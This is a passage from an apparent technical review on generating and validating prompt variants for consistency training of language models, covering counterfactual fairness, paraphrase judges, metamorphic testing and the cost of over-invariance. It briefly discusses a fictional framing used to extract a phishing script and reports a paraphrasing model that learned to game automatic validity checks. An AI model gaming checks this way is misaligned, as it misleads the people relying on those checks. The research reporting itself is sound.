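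The response should then be one that would be acceptable even if the claim were false. A fake bank message would fool customers just as well if the user had said it was for staff training, so the stated purpose doesn't justify writing it. But the purpose does suggest another response, such as a marked-up example that shows the warning signs, which would help a trainer and be of little use to a thief. The framed and unframed versions belong in the same set if the only thing that could satisfy the request is equally dangerous in anyone's hands, but not if the framing makes room for a safe response.

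Han and colleagues give a borderline example. The clean prompt asks for a phishing script, and the wrapped one asks for a film scene in which a scammer contacts a potential victim and tries to trick them. They count refusal as the right response to both, which is defensible here because the user presses for dialogue realistic enough to work in a real scam. But a model that learned to refuse every scene about a scam would also refuse screenwriters who only need to show that a scam took place.

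### Asymmetric counterfactuals

To study personal attributes such as gender, race or religion, researchers compare counterfactual pairs, which are two texts that differ only in one such attribute. They use pairs because neither text is a clean version of the other. Replacing "woman" with "man" gives a prompt that is just as specific, whereas removing an added opinion or disguise leaves a clean prompt.

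Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied a classifier that estimates whether an internet comment is toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. These predictions should match, because neither sentence is an insult. But the predictions for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" should differ, because only the first is a common insult. Garg and colleagues call pairs that need different answers asymmetric counterfactuals.

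They tested three ways of making the predictions match. Adding copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped and the labels unchanged helped only a little, leaving the two sentences about people with an 82% and an 11% chance of being toxic. Replacing every identity word with the same placeholder gave both sentences a score of 61%, which was much worse than before for the harmless sentence about straight people. The last method penalized differences between a comment's score and its score with another identity word. With a strong penalty, both sentences scored 14%.

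Garg and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only to comments that human raters had labeled non-toxic, to keep asymmetric pairs out of training. They reasoned that swapping the identity word in a harmless comment rarely produces an attack, while a toxic comment may be toxic only because of the group it names. There are exceptions, such as a harmless mention of "black power" that becomes "white power".

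Restricting the penalty to non-toxic comments did not work as a precaution. On toxic comments, the average gap between predictions for different groups still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, compared with 0.010 when a penalty of the same strength covered all comments. The model had learned nearly the same internal representation for all the identity words, so it could hardly tell the groups apart in any comment. With a stronger penalty on non-toxic comments alone, the average cosine similarity of these representations was 0.81, compared with 0.25 in the original model. A designer can therefore leave asymmetric pairs out of the set and still train the model to ignore the differences within them.

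A standard measure of overall performance did not reveal the damage, because it stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. Among comments that mentioned an identity group, the original model correctly classified 83 toxic ones that the model with the strongest penalty got wrong. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals. None of the 20 comments that only the penalized model got right had asymmetric counterfactuals.

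### Invariant, dependent and agnostic pairs

It is sometimes a mistake to treat two groups alike. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, using a 2025 benchmark called Difference Awareness. Some of its questions call for equal treatment, while in others the law, the facts or a policy such as affirmative action supports treating two groups differently. Accuracy is reported separately for each kind, so a model that always answers "no difference" scores well on the equal-treatment questions and badly on the others. Demir and colleagues used a part of the benchmark with 1,121 questions that require a difference and 698 that require equal treatment.

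They also built their own set of 2,582 prompt pairs, mostly from public collections of user requests and health questions. The two prompts in each pair differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male), and each pair has one of three labels.

| Label | When it applies | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Both versions deserve the same advice, in the same depth and tone | Cooking instructions | 1,737 |
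| Dependent | The attribute changes what a correct answer contains | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | A tailored answer and a neutral one are both reasonable | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

A pair is dependent if one version is factually impossible, if the answers must name different people, if the attribute changes a health or risk assessment, or if the request concerns a resource that differs between the groups. Anyone who labels a pair dependent must cite the specific content that would differ. Positively framed requests are invariant by default, and unclear cases are agnostic. The agnostic label is useful for any equivalence set, because the designer does not have to decide whether a doubtful pair belongs in it.

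Domain experts helped to write this policy, but a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, applied it to the pairs. Demir and colleagues report no human check of the model's labels and no measure of agreement between human annotators, so we don't know how often two informed people would give a pair the same label. Their agreement figures are for three other models, which graded responses. On invariant pairs, all three gave the same grade 81% of the time, but agreement beyond chance was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because most grades were near the top.

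Another problem is that a model added mentions of race or gender to requests that had none. These mentions are arbitrary, so by Sher and McKenzie's reasoning about framing, they carry no information. One resulting prompt is "I'm a black person. How do I achieve a long term savings goal?" A real person who chose to write that might want to hear about programs or obstacles that concern them, and a neutral answer would then ignore part of the request. Someone else might mention their race in passing and resent a tailored answer. The agnostic label seems safer for this prompt than the invariant treatment it received.

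Other pairs are much more clearly invariant. When a man and a woman asked one trained model to explain fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages, the man got a neutral comparison. The woman got an answer describing fixed rates as the safer choice because women are more likely to have low incomes and interrupted careers.

### Comparing responses by reward instead of wording

Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on conversations that mention no people. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, using a separate reward model to score its responses for quality. This made the responses more helpful but also increased the differences between groups. The reward model partly caused this increase. When it scored an identical response under both versions of a prompt, it gave the higher score to the version about a white person 69% of the time and to the version about a man 74%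 of the time.

A penalty on differences in token probabilities did not solve the problem. It penalized harmless differences, such as "he" versus "she", but allowed substantial ones. For the savings question, the measured divergence between the model's predictions for the two users was only about 0.005, even though the model told the white user that race has no bearing on saving and recommended Black-led institutions and churches to the black user. The penalty compares predictions after the same preceding words, so small differences can accumulate until the two responses differ substantially.

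Their preferred method compares how good the responses are. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ the model's responses to them, and $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score. Let $\tau$ be a program that swaps the gender or race words in a response. Training reduces

$$\tfrac12\Big(E[r(x,y)]-E[r(x,\tau(y'))]\Big)^2+\tfrac12\Big(E[r(x',y')]-E[r(x',\tau(y))]\Big)^2 .$$

Each bracket scores both sets of responses under the same prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that responses to the woman's prompt average 6 and responses to the man's prompt average 7. If the man's responses also average 6 once they are rewritten for a woman and scored under her prompt, the first bracket is zero. The original gap then came from the reward model, and training should not respond to it.

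After training on invariant pairs only, this method got the highest grades for open-ended responses, while ordinary reinforcement learning got the lowest. The token penalty scored well on multiple-choice tests of fairness but much worse on free text, so a designer who checked only multiple-choice results would have picked the wrong method. Every method left the model less even-handed than it had been before reinforcement learning. Equal average scores also do not guarantee equal content, since a list of gentle rides for a girl could earn the same reward as a list of thrilling rides for a boy.

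### What happens to the dependent pairs

Demir and colleagues then trained on invariant and dependent pairs together, along with requests that mention no people. They applied the new objective only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for the rest, because no single rule covers how dependent responses should differ. With this training, grades on dependent pairs stayed close to their starting level, whereas they fell under ordinary reinforcement learning. The model also used relevant personal information as much as the ordinarily trained one did. On agnostic pairs, it did better whether graders rewarded neutral or tailored answers, so mislabeling would matter less for those pairs.

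Demir and colleagues conclude that the model learned the boundary between the two classes. The Difference Awareness results are less favorable. On questions that require different treatment, ordinary reinforcement learning and one of the paper's simpler methods both improved accuracy, and the model trained with the preferred method was less accurate than either. On questions that require equal treatment, it kept its accuracy while the other two became less accurate. This resembles, in a milder form, what happened in Garg and colleagues' study, where training on pairs that deserve the same answer made the model less likely to give different answers when it should. On a test of yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, the gap between groups grew as much as it did under ordinary training.

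Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels encode "contestable normative claims about when demographic context should change a response". They plan to release the prompt pairs but withhold the full grading rubrics and data splits, to avoid presenting their judgments as ground truth. Their caution is understandable, but it will make it harder for other researchers to repeat the evaluation or measure how much the results depend on disputed labels. Publishing several annotators' labels, including their disagreements, would also avoid claiming a single right answer, and would let designers see which pairs people dispute before training a model on them.

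## How variant sets are generated and checked

Few designers can write a whole equivalence set by hand, so usually a program or a language model produces the variants, automatic checks discard some, and people read a sample of the rest. Every check wrongly keeps some variants and wrongly discards others, but researchers have rarely measured how many.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete pipeline for generating and checking variants. Each of the 285 original prompts pairs a person or animal at little risk with an object about to be damaged, such as a dog in a waterproof coat and a watercolor painting in the same rain, and asks which to deal with first. To find out whether wording affected the choice, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each prompt once, keeping every fact, number and option and adding no hazards or moral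 rules. Two other models then judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, was natural English and changed the wording substantially. Li and colleagues dropped a rewrite if either model rejected it on any of these grounds, which left 262. They read 50 of these and found no changes in meaning.

Reading 50 rewrites is more checking than most sets of variants get, but it can't rule out a small share of rewrites that change the meaning. If 6% of them did, a random sample of 50 would still contain none of those about one time in twenty.

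### Generating the variants

Templates are the easiest variants to check, because ten wordings can serve thousands of examples and one person can read all ten. But a mistake in a template affects every example that uses it, and a wording can suit some examples but not others, as with the three causes of the crisis and the three branches of government.

Each rule automatically makes one kind of edit, such as adding a typo or replacing a word with a synonym. Rules give exact control over the text but ignore its meaning. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the example of a misspelling rule that turned a question about the capital of Chile into one about its "apitpul". They also note that a rule can be safe for one task but not for another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings seems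 harmless to them, while replacing "great" with "superb" can raise the score a film review deserves. Even the first change has a risk, since "the highest building" could mean the one at the greatest altitude.

Back-translation, used in Kunievsky and Evans's study, translates a prompt into other languages and then back into the original. It produces fluent, varied wording without hand-written rules, but it can lose distinctions such as tense.

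A language model can make all of these changes and many others, but like human rewriters, it can also resolve an ambiguity or add a requirement. Instructions vary in how much they ask the model to preserve. Cho and colleagues told their model little more than to paraphrase the text, while Li and colleagues listed about ten things to preserve. Neither study measured how much a longer instruction helps.

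### Embedding similarity

Much of the evidence about checks comes from research on adversarial examples, which are texts changed to make a model err while supposedly keeping their meaning. Attack programs usually accept a change only if the embeddings of the original and changed texts are close enough.

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, show why high embedding similarity is a weak guarantee that two texts mean the same thing. A widely used encoder gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a cosine similarity of 0.90, slightly higher than the 0.89 it gave when "good" was replaced with "tasty" instead. They attribute this to how such encoders are trained, which is largely by predicting words or sentences from their context, since "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts.

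They then had five people judge the texts that had fooled a classifier. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, a standard attack with this encoder succeeded on 90.5% of texts by the automatic criteria. After the annotators removed the texts whose meaning had changed, the estimated success rate was 7.2%, so about 92% of the apparent successes were invalid. On short movie reviews, the rate fell from 96.4% to 41.5%.

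Raising the threshold removes bad variants but leaves very few variants overall. Herel and colleagues report that when John Morris and colleagues did this in 2020 and added grammar checks, the attack's success rate fell by more than 70%. In Herel and colleagues' own tests with the same encoder, this stricter attack fooled the classifiers on at most 2.6% of texts, although annotators accepted nearly all of the few hate-speech tweets it produced. The 2021 paper that introduced AdvGLUE, a collection of adversarial test questions, reported that about 90% of the examples from existing attacks either changed the meaning or also misled human annotators.

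Herel and colleagues' solution is an encoder that combines seven classifiers trained on labeled data, including movie and Yelp reviews. It gives the "good" and "bad" sentences a similarity of 0.63 and the "tasty" one 0.95. With this encoder, the estimated success rate on Yelp rose from 7.2% to 36.7%, but more than half of the apparent successes were still invalid. The encoder also learns mainly the distinctions in its labels, so training on reviews helps it separate "good" from "bad" but not necessarily an alarm from a reminder.

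### Scores that average over a long text

A similarity measure can miss a small change in a long text that it would catch in a short one. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes a team's entry in a competition to fool classifiers that detect misinformation. To check whether the altered texts kept their meaning, the organizers used BLEURT, a model that predicts how similar people would find two texts. The team's texts scored between 0.68 and 0.86 out of 1, but human readers judged that only 11% had kept their meaning.

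According to Lewoniewski and colleagues, part of the reason is that the automatic method compared long texts sentence by sentence and averaged the scores, whereas people judged each text as a whole. Suppose a text has six sentences, five unchanged with a score of 1 and one reversed in meaning with a score of 0.2. The average is 0.87, which looks like a close paraphrase.

About half of the individual changes the team examined introduced false information, such as turning a professional athlete into a professional maid. About a quarter reversed a statement, as when "did not have a soundtrack" became "did include a soundtrack". Only about 15% fully kept the meaning. Lewoniewski and colleagues reply that most of each text stayed intact, which is a fair point if the task is to identify the topic. But if the prompt asks whether the film had a soundtrack, that one changed sentence makes the variant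 wrong to include in the set.

### Entailment in one direction and in both

Many pipelines use an entailment model only to reject variants that contradict the original. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, reject variants to which such a model assigns at least a 20% probability of contradiction. In one variant that passed all their checks, a report that net sales fell to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million ends at "from EUR 59". The variant still sounds like bad news, so the sentiment label is unaffected, but a question about the size of the fall would no longer have a clear answer.

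Requiring entailment in both directions should catch such losses, because each text must then contain all the information in the other. Alkaeed and colleagues used a check of this kind on their medical questions, and reviewers later removed only 15 of the 1,776 variants that had passed. This suggests that the check rarely accepts wrong variants of factual descriptions. But two-way entailment still misses leaked information, and it is poorly suited to commands and formatting instructions.

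### A language model as judge

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether two prompts mean the same thing. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) tested this on 310 pairs they had labeled by hand. Each prompt describes something in a picture for another model to outline, and the variants came from programs that searched for paraphrases on which that model did worse.

The table shows three of their set-ups. The filters are a rule about capitals and final punctuation, plus a minimum embedding similarity of 0.825. The rates for invalid pairs follow from the published figures, which imply that 111 of the 310 pairs were valid. The last column applies each judge's rates to a hypothetical pool in which 5% of variants are invalid.

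| Judge | Valid pairs accepted | Invalid pairs accepted | Valid share of accepted pairs | Invalid share left in the 5% pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, short instruction | 96% | 58% | 48% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, detailed instruction and filters | 85% | 23% | 67% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, short instruction and filters | 60% | 9% | 80% | 0.7% |

With the short instruction, Qwen3 accepted nearly every valid pair and more than half of the invalid ones. The strictest setup accepted far fewer invalid pairs but rejected 40% of the valid ones. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the limits given earlier for doubtful variants can help to decide.

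The low precision comes partly from the definition of a valid pair. Zinkovich and colleagues counted a paraphrase as invalid if it changed the capitalization or the final punctuation, because their dataset mixes fragments with full sentences and models often overlooked the difference. A designer who considers such changes harmless would find the judge more accurate. More seriously, models also rated as valid some paraphrases too vague to identify the original phrase. One replaced "the sauce" with a long description of a somewhat fluid component that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish, which could equally be an oil or a dressing.

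Adding a second judge, as Li and colleagues did, helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently accepted 23% of the invalid rewrites, both would accept about 5%. If they accepted the same ones, both would still accept 23%. For models trained on similar text, the share is probably somewhere between 5% and 23%.

### Human review

The question reviewers answer matters as much as the number of reviewers. Herel and colleagues asked annotators whether two texts had a similar meaning and told them to ignore typos. Roth and colleagues asked whether the sentiment had stayed the same. Two texts can pass either test and still require different responses.

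*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which studies prompts that ask a model to grade responses, comes closer to measuring task equivalence. Claude 3 Opus wrote four variants of each grading prompt, and three annotators rated whether pairs of prompts required the same evaluation task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which the paper treats as highly equivalent. That average could mean that every pair was nearly the same, or that three-quarters of the pairs were identical in effect and the rest were entirely different.

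One pair shows what may have lowered the rating. The original prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and its variant asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal explanation can be understandable without being easy, so a careful grader might answer "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. Automatic checks showed no general problem, with an average embedding similarity of 0.93 and average similarity ratings of 79% to 84% from three models.

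In a more informative test from the same study, ten people graded responses using the different wordings. Their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the models' averaged 0.40. If people get much the same results on a task with either wording, the wordings are probably close to equivalent for that task, whatever people say about them in the abstract. This test takes more work than rating pairs, but a designer could use it for the few prompts that matter most.

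The study also reports only a weak correlation (−0.11) between embedding similarity and how consistent the models' answers were across wordings. But nearly all the prompts had similarities between 0.92 and 0.95, so a stronger correlation was unlikely to show up in such a narrow range.

### What happens to rejected variants

Li and colleagues dropped their 23 rejected rewrites without trying to repair them. Dropping can bias a set toward prompts that are easy to rewrite, but their figures suggest it did little harm. For example, GLM 5.3 Flash chose the person or animal in 17.5% of its responses to all 285 original prompts and 17.4% of its responses to the 262 they kept.

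A common alternative is to generate new rewrites until one passes, and this is riskier than it looks. Suppose a prompt is so hard to rewrite that only 20% of attempts are valid, and the judge has the error rates of Qwen3 with the short instruction. The chance that an accepted rewrite is invalid is then

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.58}{0.8\times 0.58+0.2\times 0.96}\approx 0.71 .$$

With unlimited attempts, the prompt always gets a variant, but usually a bad one. A limit of one or two attempts avoids most of these bad variants, though with a single attempt the prompt would have about a one-in-three chance of getting no variant at all. If a prompt keeps failing, its exact wording may matter.

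Rejected variants are also worth reviewing, because they are the only source of information about wrong exclusions. Alkaeed and colleagues did not review theirs, so it is unknown how many valid variants they excluded. A designer who read even 50 rejects would learn whether a filter mostly removes errors or mostly removes unusual but valid wording, which invariance training needs most.

### Metamorphic testing and its false alarms

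Software testers have long had to look for errors without an answer key. Metamorphic testing, the method that produced the false alarms about YAML files, has helped them do this since 1998. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same result for $x$ and $-x$, so a tester can detect an error without knowing the square of anything. Cho and colleagues write a metamorphic relation as

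$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathcal{R}_o\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big),$$

where $f$ is the program, $\mathcal{R}_i$ relates the inputs and $\mathcal{R}_o$ relates the outputs. For two inputs, this is the same condition that Pres and colleagues put inside their consistency score. A false alarm in metamorphic testing is therefore a case in which consistency training with the same relation would penalize a model unfairly.

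Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and a version of Mixtral called Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions, recognizing entailment, rating sentiment and identifying how two people or things are related. The models violated the expected relation in 18% of tests.

The researchers then examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The other 38% were false alarms, most often caused by bad rewrites of the input. The sample gave equal weight to each combination of model, task and relation, so the 38% is not an estimate of the false alarm rate among all violations.

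Repeating runs to separate real faults from noise can mislead. Cho and colleagues ran every violation nine more times. Of the false alarms that came from bad rewrites, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. This makes sense, because a model that reads a bad rewrite correctly will keep giving it a different answer. A designer who trained only on disagreements that recur in every run would therefore include a higher share of variants that aren't equivalent.

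Comparing the outputs caused other false alarms, even though the prompts may have been equivalent. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the similarity measure treated two answers that both meant "unknown" as different. In naming relations, 24% arose because a question had several right answers. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that answers "son" to one version and "successor" to the other is correct both times.

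*Flaw or Artifact?*, a 2025 paper, attributes much of the reported prompt sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer as wrong when the model phrases it in an unexpected way. Two equivalent prompts can then get different scores because only one of them elicits the expected phrase. A model judge is better at recognizing alternative phrasings, but judges are also sensitive to how their instructions are worded, so the judge's prompt should stay the same for every variant.

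Metamorphic tests also miss faults. In about 27% of Cho and colleagues' tests, the outputs had the expected relationship even though the answer to the original input was wrong.

### Why variants that change a model's answer are often invalid

Suppose 5% of the variants in a set are invalid, and a model changes its answer on 80% of those and on 5% of the valid ones. The share of changed answers that come from invalid variants is

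$$\frac{0.05\times 0.80}{0.05\times 0.80+0.95\times 0.05}=\frac{0.0400}{0.0875}\approx 46\% .$$

Out of 10,000 variants, 875 change the model's answer, and 400 of these are invalid. Only 54% of the apparent failures therefore come from valid variants, even though 95% of the full set is valid. The model's measured sensitivity is 8.75%, but its sensitivity to valid variants is 5%.

This matters most for methods that look for the hardest variants, the ones that change the model's answer, and train on those. Nearly half of that training would teach the model to keep its answer the same when it should change. The problem grows as models improve. If a better model changes its answer on only 1% of the valid variants and still changes it on 80% of the invalid ones, about 81% of the hardest variants are invalid. Keeping the invalid share of the hardest variants below 10% for the first model would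 require a set in which fewer than 0.7% of the variants are invalid. In the earlier table, only the strictest judge comes close to that, and it rejects 40% of the valid variants.

Roth and colleagues' study gives some direct evidence of the effect. They trained an ordinary paraphrasing model to produce variants that made a classifier less confident of the right label. They rewarded a variant only if it passed the automatic checks for similarity, contradiction and grammar. Annotators then judged financial news examples that had fooled the classifier.

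| Source of the variants | Examples that kept the original label |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing model before this training | 100% |
| Paraphrasing model after it | 59% |
| Program that searches for word changes | 50% |

All three sources had to pass the same automatic checks, but passing did not ensure the same level of validity. The checks worked for a model that was only paraphrasing but failed about half the time for methods that searched for weak points. The study was small, with 41 original texts. Its three annotators were also authors, though they did not know which method had produced each example. The untrained model fooled the classifier on only 18 of the 41 texts, and those 18 may have been easier to paraphrase.

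During training, the paraphrasing model also learned to exploit the checks. It shortened sentences drastically, added words such as "nonetheless" to soften them, and sometimes turned "fails to hit" into "hit". Roth and colleagues added rules against the first two. A check's error rate on ordinary paraphrases is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on variants from a generator that has learned to get past it.

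A changed answer can be a real error even when the variant is invalid. In another test, a classifier had to identify what kind of answer a question needs. The trained model changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?", and the classifier labeled the new question as being about an abbreviation. That label is wrong, but copying the original label, location, would also be wrong because the new question asks for directions.

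The evaluation in *SPARTA* has a similar weakness. For each prompt, Zinkovich and colleagues keep the accepted paraphrase that does the most damage. About a third of the pairs their best judge accepted were invalid, so this choice probably favors invalid paraphrases, and the reported success rates may overstate how fragile the image models are.

Selection can also make human review more efficient. In the example with 10,000 variants, people who read only the 875 that changed the model's answer would see 400 of the 500 invalid ones. Removing those 400 would cut the invalid share of the set from 5% to about 1%. Reviewers who know that a variant changed the answer could start looking for a difference in meaning, so a designer should mix in some variants that left the answer unchanged and not tell reviewers which are which.

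### Variants that are equivalent by construction

Some variants don't need their meaning checked because the way they are made guarantees the answer. The usual method is to start with a formal structure, such as a table, a graph or a set of logical rules, and compute the answer with a program. Another program then writes several prompts from the same data. For example, a list of what Anna, Ben and Carla each paid gives six prompts that differ only in the order in which they list the people, all with the same total. The shuffled premises of Chen and colleagues and the graph problems of Dong and Qin are made this way. An output map extends the method to variants whose answers should differ in a known way.

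The guarantee applies to a change paired with a particular question, so it can fail when the question changes. The six lists are equivalent for "What is the total?" but perhaps not for "Who paid last?", since readers may assume the payments are listed in the order they were made. The guarantee also requires a rule with no exceptions, and people can easily miss exceptions, as when they assume that whitespace in YAML files is harmless.

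Researchers sometimes use "by construction" too loosely. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes the equivalence of its variants as "guaranteed by construction", but a language model wrote them, and one pair swaps "understandable" for "easy to comprehend". Careful instructions and later checks make equivalence more likely but don't guarantee it.

The benchmark of Li and colleagues is a borderline case because a program generated the variants but people had to check them. The program replaced one animal or person with another and left the event, the delay and the available actions unchanged. This guarantees that the rest of the text is identical, but not that the risk is the same, since two breeds of dog may face different risks in shallow water. Five people therefore examined every candidate scene without seeing any model's response, and Li and colleagues kept a scene only if at least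 four agreed that the object faced the larger consequence.

Construction works best for arithmetic, logic, code and data, where a program can compute the right answer. It is much less useful for requests for advice, explanations or letters, because no program can compute the ideal response. Construction also guarantees only the literal answer to each prompt in a pair, and the best length or tone may still differ between them. A set of only constructed variants would exclude most of the ways people actually reword their requests.

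A designer can still use constructed pairs to test the other checks. The designer mixes pairs known to be equivalent, and pairs known not to be, into the material that a judge or reviewer sees, and measures the error rates on the designer's own kind of prompt. Those rates will probably be too low, because constructed pairs are cleaner than the prompts users write.

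## What models stop noticing, and how to test and prevent it

Training on a variant set that passes every check can still make a model worse at noticing edits that matter. A test made only of equivalent variants cannot detect this, because a model that ignores every edit gets a perfect score. The test also needs answer-changing controls, which are edits known to change the right answer.

### Synonyms, antonyms and altered digits

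Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to keep their predictions when synonyms replaced words in a text. In one task, MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested the models with synonym and antonym attacks. A synonym attack succeeds if swapping in synonyms changes the prediction, while an antonym attack succeeds if replacing one word with its opposite leaves the prediction unchanged.

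For BERT, the training cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 37% to 11% but raised that of antonym attacks from 57% to 63%. For RoBERTa, synonym attacks fell from 31% to 10% and antonym attacks rose from 56% to 67%. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell by less than two points, which was little sign of the increased vulnerability to antonyms. Tests that added or removed a "not" showed a similar trade-off on a second task, spotting duplicate questions, but no significant one on MNLI.

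The training set may explain part of this. The synonym lists came from an embedding threshold of 0.8, and embeddings often place opposites close together, so some of the "synonyms" may have been antonyms. One substitution turned "have continued to operate" into "have incessant to operate". The antonym test has errors too. Chen, Ji and Evans describe a sentence that calls the weather great and suggests going out. Changing "great" to "bad" does not affect whether a second sentence recommending outdoor activities follows from it.

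In an earlier study of images, the set of inputs treated as equivalent was too broad. Designers of robust image classifiers often treat two images as equivalent if no pixel differs by more than a fixed amount. One classifier of handwritten digits was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered images within that limit so that people would read a different digit. On 100 images altered by a program, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the same label for images of different digits.

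Models trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often. Even on images altered by 0.3 or more, a model trained only on changes of up to 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one. Ordinary test scores did not show this because the standard test images include no such borderline digits.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a better similarity measure is hard to find. If a measure always placed inputs with the same answer closer together than inputs with different answers, anyone could answer a new input by copying the label of its nearest labeled neighbor. Building the measure is therefore as hard as solving the task, so any similarity score for prompts is unlikely to separate equivalent variants from the rest perfectly.

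### A correct training set that still taught too broad a rule

Dong and Qin removed the doubt about the training set by using graphs, where a theorem determines which edits change the answer. A graph can be pictured as towns joined by roads, each with a construction cost. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects every town. If road A–B costs 2, B–C costs 5 and A–C costs 9, the tree consists of A–B and B–C. A road is left out of the tree exactly when it is the most expensive road on some loop, as A–C is here.

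Their three kinds of edit work like this on the small map:

- **Bridge attachment.** Two new towns, D and E, join the map through a single road, B–D. No new loop runs through the old roads, so each of them stays in or out of the tree as before.
- **Two-road attachment.** A second road, E–C, also connects the new towns. If B–D, D–E and E–C cost 3, 1 and 4, they form a loop with B–C. B–C is the most expensive road on that loop, so it leaves the tree.
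- **Internal edit.** Nothing new joins the map, but the cost of A–C drops from 9 to 3. A–C enters the tree and B–C leaves it.

The invariance training used only bridge attachments. These provably preserve every old answer, so the set had no wrong inclusions and its forced error was zero. The main model was a graph transformer, which has the same basic design as a language model. Dong and Qin trained it on graphs of 16 towns and tested it after attaching 16 more. They compared ordinary training with several forms of invariance training, all of which also rewarded correct answers on the original graphs.

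| Training | Changed an old answer after a bridge attachment | Responded to a two-road attachment | Responded to an internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Correct answers on attached graphs | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| The same, plus a strong penalty on differences | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Strong penalty only | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Weak penalty on internal representations | 2.02% | 79.0% | 99.5% |

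*Averages of three training runs*

A model counts as responding if it changes its answer for at least one road whose place in the tree changed. Invariance training cut errors on bridge attachments from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the method, but it also cut the response rate on two-road attachments from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. Accuracy on unedited graphs barely changed.

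If internal edits had been the only control, the loss would not have shown up, and the results would have looked like a pure improvement. Among graphs that a model solved perfectly, the share on which it both ignored the bridge attachment and got the internal edit right rose from 97.0% to as much as 98.9%.

Whether such training is worthwhile depends on how often an attachment changes the answer. The version with correct answers and a strong penalty removed 2.35 errors per 100 bridge attachments but added 28.7 missed changes per 100 two-road attachments. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this version helps only when fewer than about 8% of attachments change the answer.

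Dong and Qin did not identify the mechanism inside the network. The likely cause is that every attachment in training was harmless, so ignoring attached towns worked as well as checking for new loops and was probably easier to learn. Rewarding correct answers stopped the medical model described earlier from answering "Yes" to everything, but it did not prevent this narrower failure.

A model can ignore bridge attachments without losing its response to two-road attachments. Dong and Qin ran the ordinary model separately on each block, a part of the graph that stays connected if any one town disappears. A bridge attachment adds new blocks and leaves the old ones unchanged, so it cannot affect the old answers. Without retraining, errors on bridge attachments fell to zero, while the response to two-road attachments was 98.1%. Running the invariance-trained models in the same way recovered only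 part of what they had lost, so most of the damage was in their weights. For the version with correct answers and a strong penalty, the response rose from 68.9% to 73.4%.

These results do not prove that the form of the control caused the difference. The two-road attachments used cheaper connecting roads than the bridge attachments. Dong and Qin also drew the two-road attachments from a separate sample and kept only those that changed an answer. On graphs of 64 towns, accuracy and the response to internal edits also fell, so the damage was visible without a matching control.

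### How far this applies to language models

The graph transformer learned a single task from scratch, and its invariance training included no attachments that changed the answer. A language model has been trained on many texts in which an added sentence changes the answer, so brief invariance training may do less damage. The size of the loss also varies between kinds of network. With a weak penalty, a message-passing network, which sends information only along roads, became only slightly more invariant, yet its response to two-road attachments fell from 82.5% to 75.1%. Dong and Qin's figures are therefore a reason to test a language model, but not a basis for predicting the result.

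The closest evidence from language models concerns persuasion. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained chat models on trivia discussions in which another speaker disputes an answer. "Resist-only" training used examples where the model should keep its correct answer. Balanced training mixed these with an equal number of examples where the model should accept a correction.

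| Model | Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correct correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| | Resist-only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| | Resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
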